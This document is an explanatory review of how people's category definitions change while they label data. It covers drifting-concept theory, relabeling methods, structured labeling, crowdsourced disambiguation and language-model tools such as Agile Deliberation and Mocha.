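Tyrrell and Owens tested the method on simulated targets with 316 possible positions. It needed 13.2 questions on average, compared with 45.6 for a standard "staircase" procedure that moves up or down in steps, and its estimates were more precise. In a second simulation, where 10% of the answers were wrong, the method needed 7% more questions and its margin of error grew by 48%, compared with 372% for a faster staircase. The simulated targets only varied around a fixed average, usually by a position or two, so the simulations don't show how well the method works after a large, permanent change like the one from $600 to $300.

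Uncertainty sampling selects items near the model's boundary, so it may never select pictures that the model confidently labels "cat", such as stuffed tabbies, even if the woman sorting cat pictures has changed her mind about them. One remedy is to request labels for some random items as well. In *Active Learning with Evolving Streaming Data*, Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues (2011) tested strategies designed for changing data and found that these strategies reacted well to unexpected changes anywhere among the possible items.

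### Why repeating a question works differently for random errors

The user may also say yes or no by mistake. If they do this at random 10% of the time, they will give at least one wrong answer in six questions 47% of the time, and a single wrong answer can send the search to the wrong half of the range.

The usual solution is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. With three repeats, the chance that any of the six majorities is wrong falls to 16%, and with five it falls to 5%. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) shows that the number of repeats needed for a given level of reliability is proportional to

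1 / (½ − α)²,

where α is the error rate. Repeats are therefore cheap when errors are rare and expensive when the person is nearly guessing. An error rate of 40% requires 16 times as many repeats as a rate of 10%.

People probably make more errors near a boundary, as Uy assumed in the simulation of uncertainty sampling. A halving search soon narrows to these hard items, so most of its questions may be the ones that need the most repeats.

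Majority voting also assumes that errors are independent, and a change of mind breaks this assumption. If the agent had asked about $500 three times at the start, the user would have said yes each time, and the answer would still have been out of date two questions later. Repeating a question immediately protects against slips, but the agent can detect a change of mind only by asking again later.

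If a later answer differs, the agent still has to find out why. It could ask about $400. A user who just made a mistake will probably say yes, but one whose limit is now $300 will say no.

A learner that expects only random errors can mistake a change of mind for unreliability. In *Observation of time-dependent psychophysical functions and accounting for threshold drifts*, Doll, Veltink and Buitenweg (2015) show how this happens with a physical sensation. People received weak electrical pulses on the forearm for ten minutes and reported which ones they felt. One person's estimated threshold was 0.56 milliamps when the method assumed a fixed threshold, but rose from 0.09 to 0.95 milliamps when the method allowed for steady change.

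The fixed method's single threshold estimate was close to the average, but the method made the person seem much worse at telling weak pulses from strong ones. When Doll and colleagues tracked the threshold using 25 answers at a time, the estimated switch from "not felt" to "felt" was almost ten times as steep as with the fixed method. Similarly, a user whose limit falls steadily from $700 to $300 could seem to have a vague limit of about $500, even though they were sure of every answer.

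Outdated labels can also harm a model more than the same number of random errors. If the woman mislabels a few tabbies by accident, the many correctly labeled tabbies outweigh them. But she labeled every wildcat "cat" before she saw the lion, so the training data may contain no correctly labeled wildcats to outweigh the outdated ones. The model could get nearly every wildcat wrong while its overall accuracy stays high.

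### What the theory of drifting concepts guarantees

Learning theorists have worked out how fast a concept can change before a learner loses track of it. In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, Helmbold and Long (1994) consider a learner that sees random items one at a time, predicts each item's label, and then learns the correct one. The concept can change between items, but the old and new versions may disagree on at most a fraction Δ of all items.

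Their algorithm looks only at the most recent labels and chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. The difficulty is deciding how many labels to keep. With too few, the learner can't find the boundary accurately, and with too many, it relies on labels from an outdated concept. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error from keeping *m* labels is roughly

*d*/*m* + *m*Δ.

Here *d* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the possible rules are. It is the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible way. For a spending limit, *d* is 1, because a limit can allow or forbid any one purchase, but no limit allows a $400 purchase and forbids a $200 one.

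The error is smallest when *m* = √(*d*/Δ), where it is about 2√(*d*Δ). If purchases are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000 and the limit moves by 10 cents after each answer, Δ is 0.0001, so the learner should keep about 100 answers and will be wrong about 2% of the time. If the limit moves by $10 each time, the learner should keep only 10 answers and will be wrong about 20% of the time.

To keep the error below ε, the concept can change by no more than about ε²/*d* per item. Helmbold and Long proved that their algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit, and Long later removed that factor. Helmbold and Long also proved that no algorithm can beat the limit by more than a constant factor for two common families of rules, those that divide the items with a flat boundary and those that enclose them in a box.

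They explain this limit with a water truck driving along a dusty road. The truck is either spraying or empty, and people can tell which only by looking at a stretch of road it has already passed. The first guess about such a stretch is right only half the time. Similarly, the agent can't detect that the purchase limit has fallen until it asks about a purchase in the affected range.

The theory has to restrict how a concept can change. If a concept could switch at random between "allow everything" and "allow nothing" after each item, old labels would be useless and any learner would be wrong half the time. The user's drop from $600 to $300 is milder, but it changes the answer for 30% of purchases at once. If a concept could change that much at every step, the rough formula would give an error above 100%, so it would guarantee nothing.

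Later work allows the boundary to jump occasionally. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* shows that a learner's share of mistakes can shrink toward zero if the average change per item does too. For many families of rules, no learner can guarantee this otherwise. A person can therefore change their mind sharply, as long as they do so less and less often. A learner can eventually catch up if people's concepts settle, as some of the evidence suggests, but it will keep making mistakes if new kinds of item keep causing revisions at a steady rate.

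The learner doesn't need to know in advance how fast the concept will change. The algorithm in that paper uses the longest run of recent labels that a single rule can fit with few mistakes, and ignores the rest. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) also presents an algorithm that works without being given the speed of change, with almost the same error as one that is given it. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) deals with the same trade-off when estimating how common each kind of item is.

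A moving boundary is easier to track when it moves regularly. According to *Resolution Limits of Non-Adaptive 20 Questions Search for a Moving Target* (2022), searching for something that moves at a constant unknown speed is like searching for a stationary target in twice as many dimensions. The searcher has to find both a starting point and a speed, so reaching the same precision takes about twice as many questions. But people who revise a concept after seeing a lion don't move their boundary at a constant speed.

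A learner that chooses which items to have labeled still needs fewer labels when the concept drifts, but it can never stop requesting them. For flat boundaries and evenly spread items, *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* gives an algorithm that requests labels for a share of items proportional to √(*d*Δ), up to logarithmic factors. In each batch of items, the algorithm starts from an arbitrary boundary and requests a label for every item for a while, then requests labels only for items near the boundary it has found. Requesting every label at the start of each batch would be wasteful if the concept were fixed.

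Both papers assume that the concept's changes don't depend on which items come up. In concept evolution, the items often cause the change, as "Nike" did for the EvalGen participants and rare blue dots did for the Harvard students. The guarantees therefore don't directly apply to a learner whose questions lead people to revise their concepts.

### Discarding or down-weighting old labels

The simplest fix is to discard old labels. If the agent keeps only the last four answers in the purchase example, it drops the outdated yes to $500. The limit could then be anywhere from $0 to $515.63, which is correct but imprecise, and the agent needs about five more questions to narrow the range to $16. A user whose limit had been $510 all along would have given the same six answers, so for that user the five extra questions would be unnecessary. Asking about $500 again takes one question, whether or not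 the limit has moved.

Discarding earlier labels is especially wasteful when a revision affects few items. If the woman discards everything she labeled before the lion, she loses dozens of correct labels for tabbies and dogs to remove one wrong label for a wildcat.

A gentler approach is to gradually reduce the weight of older labels. If each label has 0.9 times the weight of the next one, a label from 20 answers ago has about 12% of the newest label's weight. Helmbold and Long thought this might work better than a sharp cutoff, but left the question open.

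Weighting can't fix the purchase example by itself. A limit of $510 agrees with all six answers, so it remains the best fit however little the first answer counts. Looking back only as far as one rule fits the answers also fails, because one rule fits all six. Both methods need answers that contradict each other. Once the user has said no to $500, weighting correctly favors the new answer over the old one.

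### Relabeling only what a revision affects

The agent's task is much easier if the user says, "My limit is $300 now." The agent can then change the stored answer for $500 from yes to no and keep the other five, without asking anything.

Lamaakal developed a method in August 2026 that does this for large databases, using changes such as the bank's lower threshold for suspicious transactions. It starts by comparing the old and new definitions to find which conditions have changed. It then looks at each record's provenance, meaning the stored information about which conditions produced its label, and sorts the records into three groups:

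- *Stable records* can't have changed. If a rule requires both A and B, and only B changes, any record that fails A still fails the rule.
- *Exactly determined records* may have changed, and a program can work out the new label by running the new rule.
- *Ambiguous records* depend on missing information or expert judgment, so a program can't settle them. The method sends a selection of these to people, favoring records that are uncertain and that represent many others.

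Finally, the method updates the model using the new labels and some stable records, included so that the model doesn't get worse at cases the revision didn't affect.

Lamaakal tested the method on four collections totalling more than nine million records: mobile payments, census data, network traffic and research papers. The definitions changed in several ways, such as moving a threshold, adding a condition or replacing "or" with "and". The table gives average results for five kinds of change. F1 combines the share of items a model puts in a class that belong there with the share of items belonging there that it finds. The scores are averages over the classes, and 100 is perfect.

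| Method | Records rechecked | F1 | Update time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 0% | 78.9 | 0 s |
| Recheck everything and retrain | 100% | 90.7 | 993 s |
| Use only the newest fifth of the records | 20% | 85.8 | 389 s |
| Recheck the records the model is least sure about | 14.7% | 87.6 | 226 s |
| Lamaakal's method | 14.7% | 90.2 | 179 s |

Lamaakal's method did almost as well as rechecking everything and took less than a fifth of the time. Using only recent records did noticeably worse, which supports the case against discarding older records when the new definition is known. With the same choice of records but full retraining, an update took 515 seconds, so rechecking fewer records accounted for a little more than half of the time saved. Updating the model instead of retraining it saved the rest.

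The figures for how many outdated labels each method caught are harder to trust. In theory, the method should catch them all, because it skips only records that provably can't have changed. It reportedly caught 94.6%, and a version without the step that certifies records as stable caught 98.4%, so that step may have wrongly cleared some records. Rechecking a random 14.7% of the records should have caught about 14.7% of the outdated labels, but it reportedly caught 71.1%, so the measure may not be a simple share of the outdated labels.

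None of the results in the table used human labels. A separate experiment tested ambiguous revisions with between 1 and 32 new labels. Choosing uncertain records only from the data that the revision had made ambiguous gave an F1 of 86.9 with eight labels, while choosing them from the whole collection gave 85.8 with 32. Knowing where a revision applies can therefore save a lot of labeling. But calculating the scores required a known right answer for every record, so the experiment can't show what happens when the person is still making up their mind.

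The method also stores earlier definitions in case they return. When a definition came back after two others had replaced it, the model's accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 91.5% the first time. This is a good reason to keep old labels with their dates instead of overwriting them, since the woman may later decide that wildcats are cats after all.

### When there is no explicit definition

Lamaakal's method requires both definitions to be ones a program can run. "Amount above 3,000" works because every transaction has an amount. A person can follow "house cats only", but a collection of pictures has no field that records whether the cat is a house cat. Most of the woman's affected pictures would therefore be ambiguous, and she would have to look at them herself.

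When the boundary moves, the learner mainly loses time rechecking her labels. Suppose she has labeled 500 pictures, 150 of them "cat", and eight of those show wildcats. At five seconds each, rechecking all 500 takes about 42 minutes. But narrowing "cat" to house cats can only remove pictures from that label, so she needs to recheck only the 150, which takes 12 and a half minutes.

She could save more time by checking a random sample first. If she looks at 30 of the 150 and changes none, a widespread problem is unlikely, because if a tenth of the labels were out of date, she would miss them all only about 3% of the time. But a sample is a poor way to find something rare. It would miss all eight wildcats about 16% of the time, and finding one wouldn't tell her where the others are.

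Recording why she made each difficult decision would help more. She put the first wildcat in "cat" because it looked like a large tabby. If she had written that reason down each time she used it, she could now review only the pictures with that note.

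## Does grouping unclear cases help people revise consistently?

Writing the same note on many pictures is tedious. *Structured labeling*, an interface that Kulesza and colleagues proposed in 2014, lets the woman write the note once, as a tag on a group of pictures, and later change the label of the whole group. Researchers built several tools like this between about 2010 and 2024. These tools relied on people, or on simple measures of similarity, for work that a language model can now do.

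### Groups, tags and moves

Amershi demonstrates the interface on cat pictures. The labeler still has two piles, "cat" and "not cat", but each pile can hold several groups. Each pile starts with one group, "definitely cat" or "definitely not cat", and the tabbies and dogs go there as usual.

When an unclear picture arrives, the labeler starts a new tagged group in whichever pile seems closer. Suppose the woman leans toward counting lions as cats this time. She makes a group called "lions" inside "cat" and adds each new lion to it. After 500 pictures, she realizes she wants only house cats, so she drags the group into the other pile.

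| | Groups in "cat" | Groups in "not cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | definitely cat (140), lions (12), cat posters (5) | definitely not cat (343) |
| After the move | definitely cat (140), cat posters (5) | definitely not cat (343), lions (12) |

That one move changes 12 labels. A program trained on the new labels gets 145 examples of cats instead of 157, and none of them is a lion.

The labeler can also merge groups, such as "lions" and "tigers", if she notices that she treats them alike. Or she can split a group like "cat posters", which might contain both close-ups of a poster and bedrooms with a poster on the wall, if she wants to keep only the close-ups.

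The tags are meant to help people remember what they decided, for example about cats in the far corner of a picture. Seeing the groups side by side can also reveal a possible conflict, such as "cartoon cats" under "cat" but "cat posters" under "not cat".

However, people can only group the pictures they notice are unclear. The woman would have put the first Scottish wildcat in "definitely cat" without hesitating. When she later sees the lion and starts to care about wildness, any wildcats are mixed in with 140 ordinary cats, and she has to find them before she can separate them.

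### How the assisted version suggests a group

A second version of the interface recommends a group for each new item and shows the labeler similar items. A patent on the invention, *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, lists several ways to measure similarity. One of them, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), gives each word on a web page the weight

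number of times the word appears × log(*N*/*n*),

where *N* is the number of pages in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more. In a collection of 1,000 pages, if "garden" appears on 500 and "botanical" on 10, each use of "botanical" has almost seven times the weight of a use of "garden".

The program can then compare two pages by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they use words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. For example, one page might mention "garden" ten times and "botanical" three times. If we ignore all other words, its similarity is 0.997 to a shorter page with four "gardens" and one "botanical", but only 0.45 to a page with ten "gardens" and no "botanical". If the first page is in a group called "botanical gardens", the program would suggest that group for the second page but probably not for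 the third.

The patent also mentions the "shortest link", which presumably means comparing a new item with the closest member of a group. This works well for a varied group, since the item has to resemble only one member. But one odd choice can lead to others. If the woman puts a lynx in "lions", the system may suggest "lions" for the next lynx, and if she accepts, the group will contain two lynxes.

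Showing her similar items could help with the wildcats. If the program shows her the pictures most like a lion, and one is a wildcat she put in "definitely cat", she can reconsider it then. This depends on the program measuring similarity by something relevant. A Scottish wildcat looks much more like a tabby than a lion, so a program that compares appearance may not show it to her.

### Evidence that people revise more

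Kulesza and colleagues ran five experiments, including a controlled lab study, and found that people labeled more consistently with structured labeling than with traditional labeling. According to Amershi, people also revised their labels significantly more often and preferred the new interface. The reported tests of label consistency, number of groups and number of revisions all gave p values of about 0.038 or lower. Each test has two degrees of freedom, which would fit a comparison of three versions (traditional, structured and assisted).

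These results are unlikely to be due to chance, but p values don't measure how large the improvements were. A test across three versions also shows only that at least two of them differ, so it can't by itself show whether the suggested groups helped more than grouping alone.

People who changed more labels were more consistent, which makes sense because someone has to change old labels to make them match a new decision. Suppose the woman labels eight wildcats "cat", changes her mind, and labels the next four "not cat". Only 52% of the possible pairs of wildcats then have matching labels, but every pair matches if she goes back and changes the first eight.

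Structured labeling makes it easier to act on a change of mind, so people could make more revisions without their concepts changing more. Someone with two plain piles might change her mind just as often but leave the old labels because finding them is too much trouble. In the assisted version, some of the consistency could come from the program, because a person who accepts every suggestion will treat similar items alike without thinking about them.

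A study of CueFlik, a web image search tool, gives separate evidence that people benefit from being able to revise. CueFlik learns a visual concept, such as "pictures with quiet scenery", from images that a user marks as fitting or not fitting. It then reorders the search results to put the most likely matches first. In *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) let some users revise what they had taught CueFlik by undoing a step, removing an example or returning to an earlier model.

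People readily used these options, and their models of difficult concepts improved. *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011), a summary of the same researchers' work on CueFlik, reports that people revised in 68% of the tasks where they could and ended up with better models in the same amount of time. One participant said that working without revision "felt a little like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key".

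This supports letting people take labels back, but it doesn't show that their concepts changed. A CueFlik user might remove an example just because the results looked worse after adding it. In an earlier experiment without these options, participants often kept adding examples after reaching their best model, and the model then got worse. Letting people revise didn't fully solve this problem, since they still sometimes finished with a model worse than their best one.

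### Getting other people to find the unclear cases

The woman didn't hesitate over the wildcat, but someone else might have found it unclear. Revolt, a crowdsourcing system that Chang, Amershi and Kamar presented in 2017, uses disagreement between people to find unclear cases. Several online workers first vote on whether an item belongs in the category. If they disagree, they explain their votes, read one another's explanations, and sort the disputed items into groups such as "wild cats" or "drawings of cats". The person who asked for the labels then reviews the groups and decides which ones to include in the category.

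In ordinary crowdsourcing, that person has to write guidelines first, which means foreseeing the lion. With Revolt, she can wait for the workers to find the lions and posters. Chang and colleagues found that Revolt produced high-quality labels without guidelines, but at a higher cost than traditional crowdsourced labeling. They also found it more accurate and cheaper than a version in which workers didn't collaborate.

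The extra work of grouping unclear cases is easier to justify if the concept's boundary is likely to move, because the person can later include or exclude a whole category without collecting new labels.

Revolt was designed for yes-or-no categories. *DynamicLabels* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to sets of several labels, such as "forest", "mountain" and "city" for pictures of scenery. A machine learning practitioner looks at 50 images and drafts a set of labels. Crowd workers then each invent their own labels for 30 images from a collection of 200, before seeing the draft so that it doesn't influence them. Then they sort the same images using the draft labels. If an image doesn't fit any label, they mark it "others" and say why.

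The practitioner sees how many images the labels cover, which pairs of labels workers confuse most, and what labels workers invented. Before making some changes, such as replacing two labels with one a worker invented, the practitioner can preview the effect on coverage and confusion.

Sixteen practitioners used DynamicLabels for one set of images and a simpler system for another. One set showed natural scenes and the other event fliers. The simpler system displayed the workers' choices and the majority answer for each image. Thirteen practitioners rated DynamicLabels as more helpful for deciding what to change. Twelve split or merged labels at least once with DynamicLabels, compared with six with the simpler system.

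One practitioner had described the label "nature" as any poster mainly about nature. After finding that workers had put yoga fliers under it, the practitioner changed the description to posters about plants, forests and nature. The original wording had seemed clear until an unforeseen item came up, as with "Nike" in the EvalGen study.

Workers also disagreed because some of them made mistakes. Park and colleagues checked a sample of the labels that workers chose from the practitioners' drafts and judged about 91% correct for scenes but only 73% for fliers. Five workers labeled each image, so if their mistakes were independent, all five would be right for about 61% of scenes and 21% of fliers. A practitioner therefore has to look at disputed fliers to see whether the label is unclear or somebody misread the flier. Some practitioners lost trust in the feedback because it was less accurate than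 they had expected.

Revolt can also miss unclear cases when workers agree. If every worker mistakes the wildcat for an ordinary tabby, they will all vote "cat", and Revolt won't prompt them to explain their votes.

### Why consistent labels can still be wrong

Grouping makes someone's labels agree with one another but doesn't ensure that they match what that person wants. Suppose the woman hasn't thought much about lions and has a 30% chance of choosing the label she would reject on reflection. If she labels 12 lions separately and each choice is independent, she will get 3.6 wrong on average. If she puts them in one group and chooses once, there is a 30% chance that all 12 are wrong, so the average is still 3.6.

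The grouped labels are perfectly consistent, but they could be worse for a program learning from them. If each of the 12 labels were chosen separately, there would be an 88% chance that most were right, so a program that follows the majority would usually learn the right rule. If a single choice set all 12 labels, the program would learn the right rule only 70% of the time.

In practice, her choices about lions probably wouldn't be independent, since she would remember the previous one. She may also think harder about a group than about one picture. If her decision about the group is right at least 88% of the time, grouping doesn't hurt the program. If she gets it wrong, she can correct all 12 labels with one move, but she may never reopen a tidy group because it looks settled.

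A group can also contain pictures that she would separate if she looked at each one. A "lions" group might include a stuffed toy lion and a house cat in a lion costume. When she moves the group to "not cat", the house cat goes with it. She could guard against this by opening a few of the least typical pictures before each move.

Scores based on consistency can make matters worse if people try to raise them. One version of CueFlik showed a graph of each model's reliability, estimated by leave-one-out cross-validation. The program set aside one labeled example, trained on the others, checked whether it could predict the missing label, and repeated this for every example. This tests how well a person's labels fit together under the model.

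People who had the graph spent more time and did more work, but their models were no better. Amershi and colleagues report that these participants seemed to treat the score as something to maximize. One said, "I wanted the graph to go up instead of concentrating on" the results. One easy way to raise the score is to remove images the program gets wrong. If someone has labeled 20 images and the program gets only the two posters wrong, removing both raises the score from 90% to 100% but leaves the program with less information about posters.

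DynamicLabels has a similar weakness. Ten of the 16 practitioners tried to reduce the number of conflicts, meaning images that workers labeled differently. Merging two labels removes every conflict between them, so a set with only one label would have no conflicts. One practitioner merged "city" and "countryside" into "manmade", which may have suited the purpose but would be bad for anyone who wanted to tell cities from countryside. Practitioners liked the tool and used it to reorganize their labels, but Park and colleagues didn't test the quality of the finished label sets, so it's unclear whether the new labels were better.

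In *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, Dudley and Kristensson (2018) cite the work on concept evolution as evidence that users can be unreliable, and say that a well-designed interface can make them more consistent. That is true, but consistency is a poor goal by itself, because an interface could achieve it by locking each group's label after the first picture, which would prevent people from changing their minds.

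As with grading criteria, a better test is whether the labels predict the woman's answers for new pictures. If grouping only made her stick to her first guesses, a model trained on the grouped labels would predict those answers no better than a model trained on labels from two plain piles.

### Is the extra effort worthwhile?

Grouping saves time overall only if people revise often enough. Without groups, the woman spends 12 and a half minutes rechecking her 150 "cat" pictures at each revision. If choosing a group adds two seconds for each of 500 pictures and writing each of 20 tags takes ten seconds, grouping takes 20 minutes, so she would have to make two such revisions before she saved any time. If she groups only the 50 pictures she finds unclear and leaves the rest in the two "definitely" groups, grouping takes five minutes and one revision is enough.

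A person labeling examples doesn't know in advance how many revisions she will make. In *Power to the People*, Amershi and colleagues suggest that users will put time into improving a learning system only if they expect the benefits to be worth the effort. Someone who believes her idea of a cat is already clear has little reason to group unclear cases, though she may be the person who most needs the groups when she has to decide whether a lion counts.

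Practitioners spent longer refining their labels with DynamicLabels than with the simpler system. They averaged 19.5 minutes compared with 16.8 for scenes, and 32.4 minutes compared with 17.4 for fliers. The extra time is reasonable if it prevents thousands of images from getting poor labels, but it is a lot for somebody sorting holiday photographs.

More time with unclear cases doesn't always produce a better model either. In an earlier CueFlik experiment, people who saw only the best and worst matches trained better models, with fewer examples and in less time, than people who saw all the images ranked from most to least likely to match. Amershi and colleagues think the doubtful images in the middle of the ranking may have drawn people into fixing minor inconsistencies, and the program may then have learned irrelevant details.

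That is a reason to be selective about which unclear cases to work on. Deciding how to label lions matters if the collection contains hundreds of them, or if a mistake about them would be serious. If there is only one, the woman could leave it out and lose very little.

### What later tools keep

Later tools also let people change many labels with one decision. When a database has a written rule, Lamaakal's method does this without anyone grouping the records first.

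Other tools also keep the reasons people give for unclear cases. In *Agile Deliberation*, the person who owns a concept comments on particular images that other people have rated wrongly, and a language model uses the comments to rewrite the concept's definition. These comments serve some of the same purposes as tags in structured labeling. But a tag applies only to the pictures people have put in its group, while a definition that excludes wild animals also applies to wildcats still labeled "definitely cat".

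## Can language models help people refine a concept?

Language models can help people define a category by searching a large collection for unclear cases and turning people's comments on those cases into a better definition.

*Agile Deliberation*, from Google Research and the University of Washington, does both for categories of images. Earlier systems mostly assumed users already knew what they wanted. For example, *Agile Modeling* (2023) let people build a classifier for a subjective category in under 30 minutes by labeling images. In *Modeling Collaborator*, Toubal (2024) had language models do most of the work of training such a classifier.

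Agile Deliberation first examined 20 category definitions by professional content moderators and interviewed five moderators. The moderators usually started by listing what counted and what didn't, then looked for images that were hard to classify. For the category "beautiful images", which included city parks and excluded factories, one such image showed an industrial site that had become a park. Finding these images took a long time because similarity searches mostly returned images that looked alike but weren't borderline.

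### From "healthy food" to a definition

Suppose a user starts with only the name "healthy food". A language model suggests kinds of image that might or might not belong, and the user looks at examples and decides about each kind. One definition produced this way included healthy dishes, such as salads and grain bowls, and healthy drinks, such as smoothies and fresh juice. It excluded three things:

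- processed foods such as pizza, mayonnaise and whipped cream
- farming scenes and raw ingredients
- images where food isn't the main subject, such as people shopping for groceries.

The definition also works as the classifier. A model that can interpret images checks each image against the definition. To fit, an image must match at least one inclusion and no exclusions.

This definition already has a problem. A salad with a mayonnaise dressing is a healthy dish, but it contains an excluded food. The rule keeps it out, though the user may not have meant to exclude every salad with a creamy dressing. A round of refinement could deal with this as follows:

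1. A language model writes search phrases for doubtful cases, such as "salads with heavy mayo dressings", and the system finds 50 to 100 images for each phrase.
2. The system sorts the images into clusters that look alike. It picks one cluster, favoring those where the user has often disagreed with the classifier or written comments.
3. A model looks at 25 images from the cluster and writes a sentence about what is unclear in each. The system chooses five images with similar sentences, such as five salads with creamy dressings.
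4. The user labels the five images and sees the classifier's answers and reasons. Where they disagree, the user explains why, for example: "too much cream in this salad; a light drizzle can be in-scope".
5. A language model uses these comments to write five new definitions. The system keeps the three that best match the labels on the five new images. From those three, it picks the one that best matches every label the user has given so far.

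The user can edit the chosen definition before the next round.

### Why the system looks for unclear meanings

One reason *Agile Deliberation* gives for not using uncertainty sampling is that these models' confidence is a poor guide to what people find unclear. A model might be 98% sure that granola is healthy when the user can't decide, and unsure about a plain salad because the photograph is blurry.

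The other reason is that the images are meant to help the user think. Comparing five salads with different amounts of dressing can help the user answer a single question, whereas five images that the model is unsure about for different reasons give the user five unrelated questions.

To find out what is unclear about an image, the system has a model classify it. The system then prompts the model to assume that the user disagrees and to explain what in the definition could cause the disagreement. If the model finds no plausible explanation, the system treats the image as clear. This method can reveal a gap in the definition even when the model is confident in its classification.

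However, the method can find only the doubts that a language model generates. Someone who thinks of healthy food as food that doesn't trigger their migraines might never get a question about aged cheese. The system partly makes up for this by returning to clusters where the user has disagreed or commented, but this works only after the user has seen a relevant image.

As with uncertainty sampling, users see mostly doubtful images, which could itself move their boundary.

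### What the test found

Nine people, none of whom had worked as a professional content moderator, tested the system in two 90-minute sessions each. In one session they used Agile Deliberation, and in the other they refined a definition by hand, using an image search engine and, if they wanted, a definition from Modeling Collaborator. They spent about 45 minutes on the definition and then labeled 200 new images to test it.

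The sessions covered two categories, "healthy food" and "paid to play" (images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment). Each person used the two methods on different categories, because someone who had already defined healthy food would be influenced by that definition in a second session on the same category.

The table shows average F1 scores. The starting classifier used only a short description of the category, and the automatic definition came from Modeling Collaborator without human feedback.

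| Category | How people refined it | Starting classifier | Automatic definition | Final definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play | By hand | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food | By hand | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The scores rose by 0.11 and 0.10 with Agile Deliberation, while with manual refinement one rose by 0.08 and the other fell by 0.03. But each row averages only about four or five people, and the groups started from different scores. The people who refined "healthy food" by hand started at 0.82, so they had much less room to improve.

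For "paid to play", where the starting scores were closer, the advantage of Agile Deliberation was only 0.03. When the same definitions were tested on two smaller models, those refined by hand improved the score more (by 0.15 and 0.12) than those from Agile Deliberation (0.06 and 0.10). This may be partly because the system had chosen its definitions to suit a different model. Still, the study is weak evidence that the tool produces better classifiers than careful manual work.

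There is better evidence that the tool makes the work easier. All nine people preferred it, and they rated it as taking less effort (3.1 compared with 4.7). When working by hand, people tried an average of about seven searches and often kept looking for the same kind of doubtful case. One participant said it was "hard for me to think of queries that will contradict my definitions". With Agile Deliberation, people considered a wider range of questions, such as whether a dish still being prepared should count.

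### Did the tool change what people wanted?

The researchers had participants label the test images after finishing their definitions because a subjective category has no fixed set of right answers, and a ready-made test set can't reflect changes in a user's idea. If the woman sorting cats had labeled her test pictures before she saw the lion, a classifier that correctly left out wildcats would have lost points.

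But labels collected afterward can't show whether the tool learned what the user wanted or the user adopted the tool's definition. Someone who has spent 45 minutes working on a definition that excludes raw ingredients will probably remember that rule when a picture of raw carrots comes up in the test.

The unequal starting scores for "healthy food" suggest that this may matter. The starting classifier used the same short description for everyone, so the difference between 0.48 and 0.82 must come mainly from how people labeled the test images. People who had used Agile Deliberation agreed with about 33% of the classifier's "healthy" labels, compared with 73% for people who had worked by hand. Neither group called many other images healthy. If the classifier picked roughly the same images each time, the people who had worked by hand counted more than twice as many images as healthy food.

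The two groups may have had different ideas about food from the start, or Agile Deliberation may have narrowed people's idea of healthy food by suggesting exclusions they hadn't considered. For "paid to play", people who used the tool accepted slightly more images than the other group, so the tool doesn't seem to narrow every category. The low starting score for "healthy food" also suggests that people who used the tool didn't simply accept the model's first idea of the category.

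To find out, researchers could have people label the test images before and after using a tool. If people who used Agile Deliberation became much stricter and people who worked by hand didn't, the tool would be the likely cause. Labeling 200 images at the start could itself make people rethink the category, so a third group should skip that first round.

### When earlier labels hold a definition back

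Agile Deliberation scores each new definition against all of the user's labels, including any the user no longer agrees with. Suppose a user has labeled 20 images and called ten healthy, including five glasses of fruit juice. The next batch contains five smoothies, which make her think about sugar. She labels all five "not healthy" and comments that sweet drinks shouldn't count. She would now reject the juice too.

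A language model might write these two definitions, among others:

- "Exclude all sweet drinks" matches the five new labels but contradicts the five old labels for juice. Its F1 score on all 25 labels is 0.67.
- "Exclude smoothies" matches all 25 labels, so its F1 score is 1.

The system would choose "exclude smoothies", although she now means "exclude all sweet drinks". If she changed the five juice labels, the two scores would swap, and the system would choose correctly.

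*Agile Deliberation* doesn't describe a way for users to change their earlier labels. A user who changed her mind about juice could edit the definition by hand to exclude it. But the next round would still compare new definitions with her old labels, so a definition that included juice again would have an advantage.

Checking the old labels is useful because a comment about one batch could otherwise undo earlier decisions that the user still agrees with. It would be better to keep the check but show the user any old labels that a promising definition contradicts. In this example, she would see five glasses of juice and could change all five labels at once, much as she could with a group in structured labeling.

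The test doesn't show how often outdated labels caused trouble. F1 scores generally improved but fluctuated between rounds. The researchers attribute the fluctuation partly to the quick method they used to choose definitions so that people wouldn't have to wait, but outdated labels could also have contributed.

### Showing people nearly identical examples

A user who rejects one of five salads with creamy dressings may not know why, because the salads may also differ in size, ingredients and presentation. Mocha, the tool in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories*, avoids this problem by changing only part of a sentence.

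Mocha learns simple rules from a user's labels. After someone labels a few restaurant reviews, it might learn that a sentence with "delicious", "good" or a similar word is about the product. A language model then rewrites a sentence so that it still fits this rule but seems to belong to another category. For instance, it could change "Breakfast was delicious" to "Breakfast was good but overpriced", which is more about price. Mocha shows unchanged words in gray and new words in black, and highlights the part that fits the rule.

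Labeling the new sentence helps correct the rule and can also make the user think about whether a sentence about an overpriced breakfast concerns the product, the price or both. The idea comes from variation theory, an account of how people learn concepts. For example, a student who sees triangles in many orientations can work out that a triangle needs three sides but doesn't need to point upward.

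Eighteen people tried three versions of the tool for 25 minutes each, sorting either business reviews by topic or sentences from tales by emotion. They labeled an average of 85 items when the tool showed nearly identical sentences with the changes highlighted, about 70 with the same kind of sentences but no highlighting, and about 71 with generated sentences that didn't follow the learned rules. They also felt they learned more about the data from the highlighted version. Without highlighting, nearly identical sentences didn't help people label more items or feel they learned more, so it seems important for people to see quickly what has changed.

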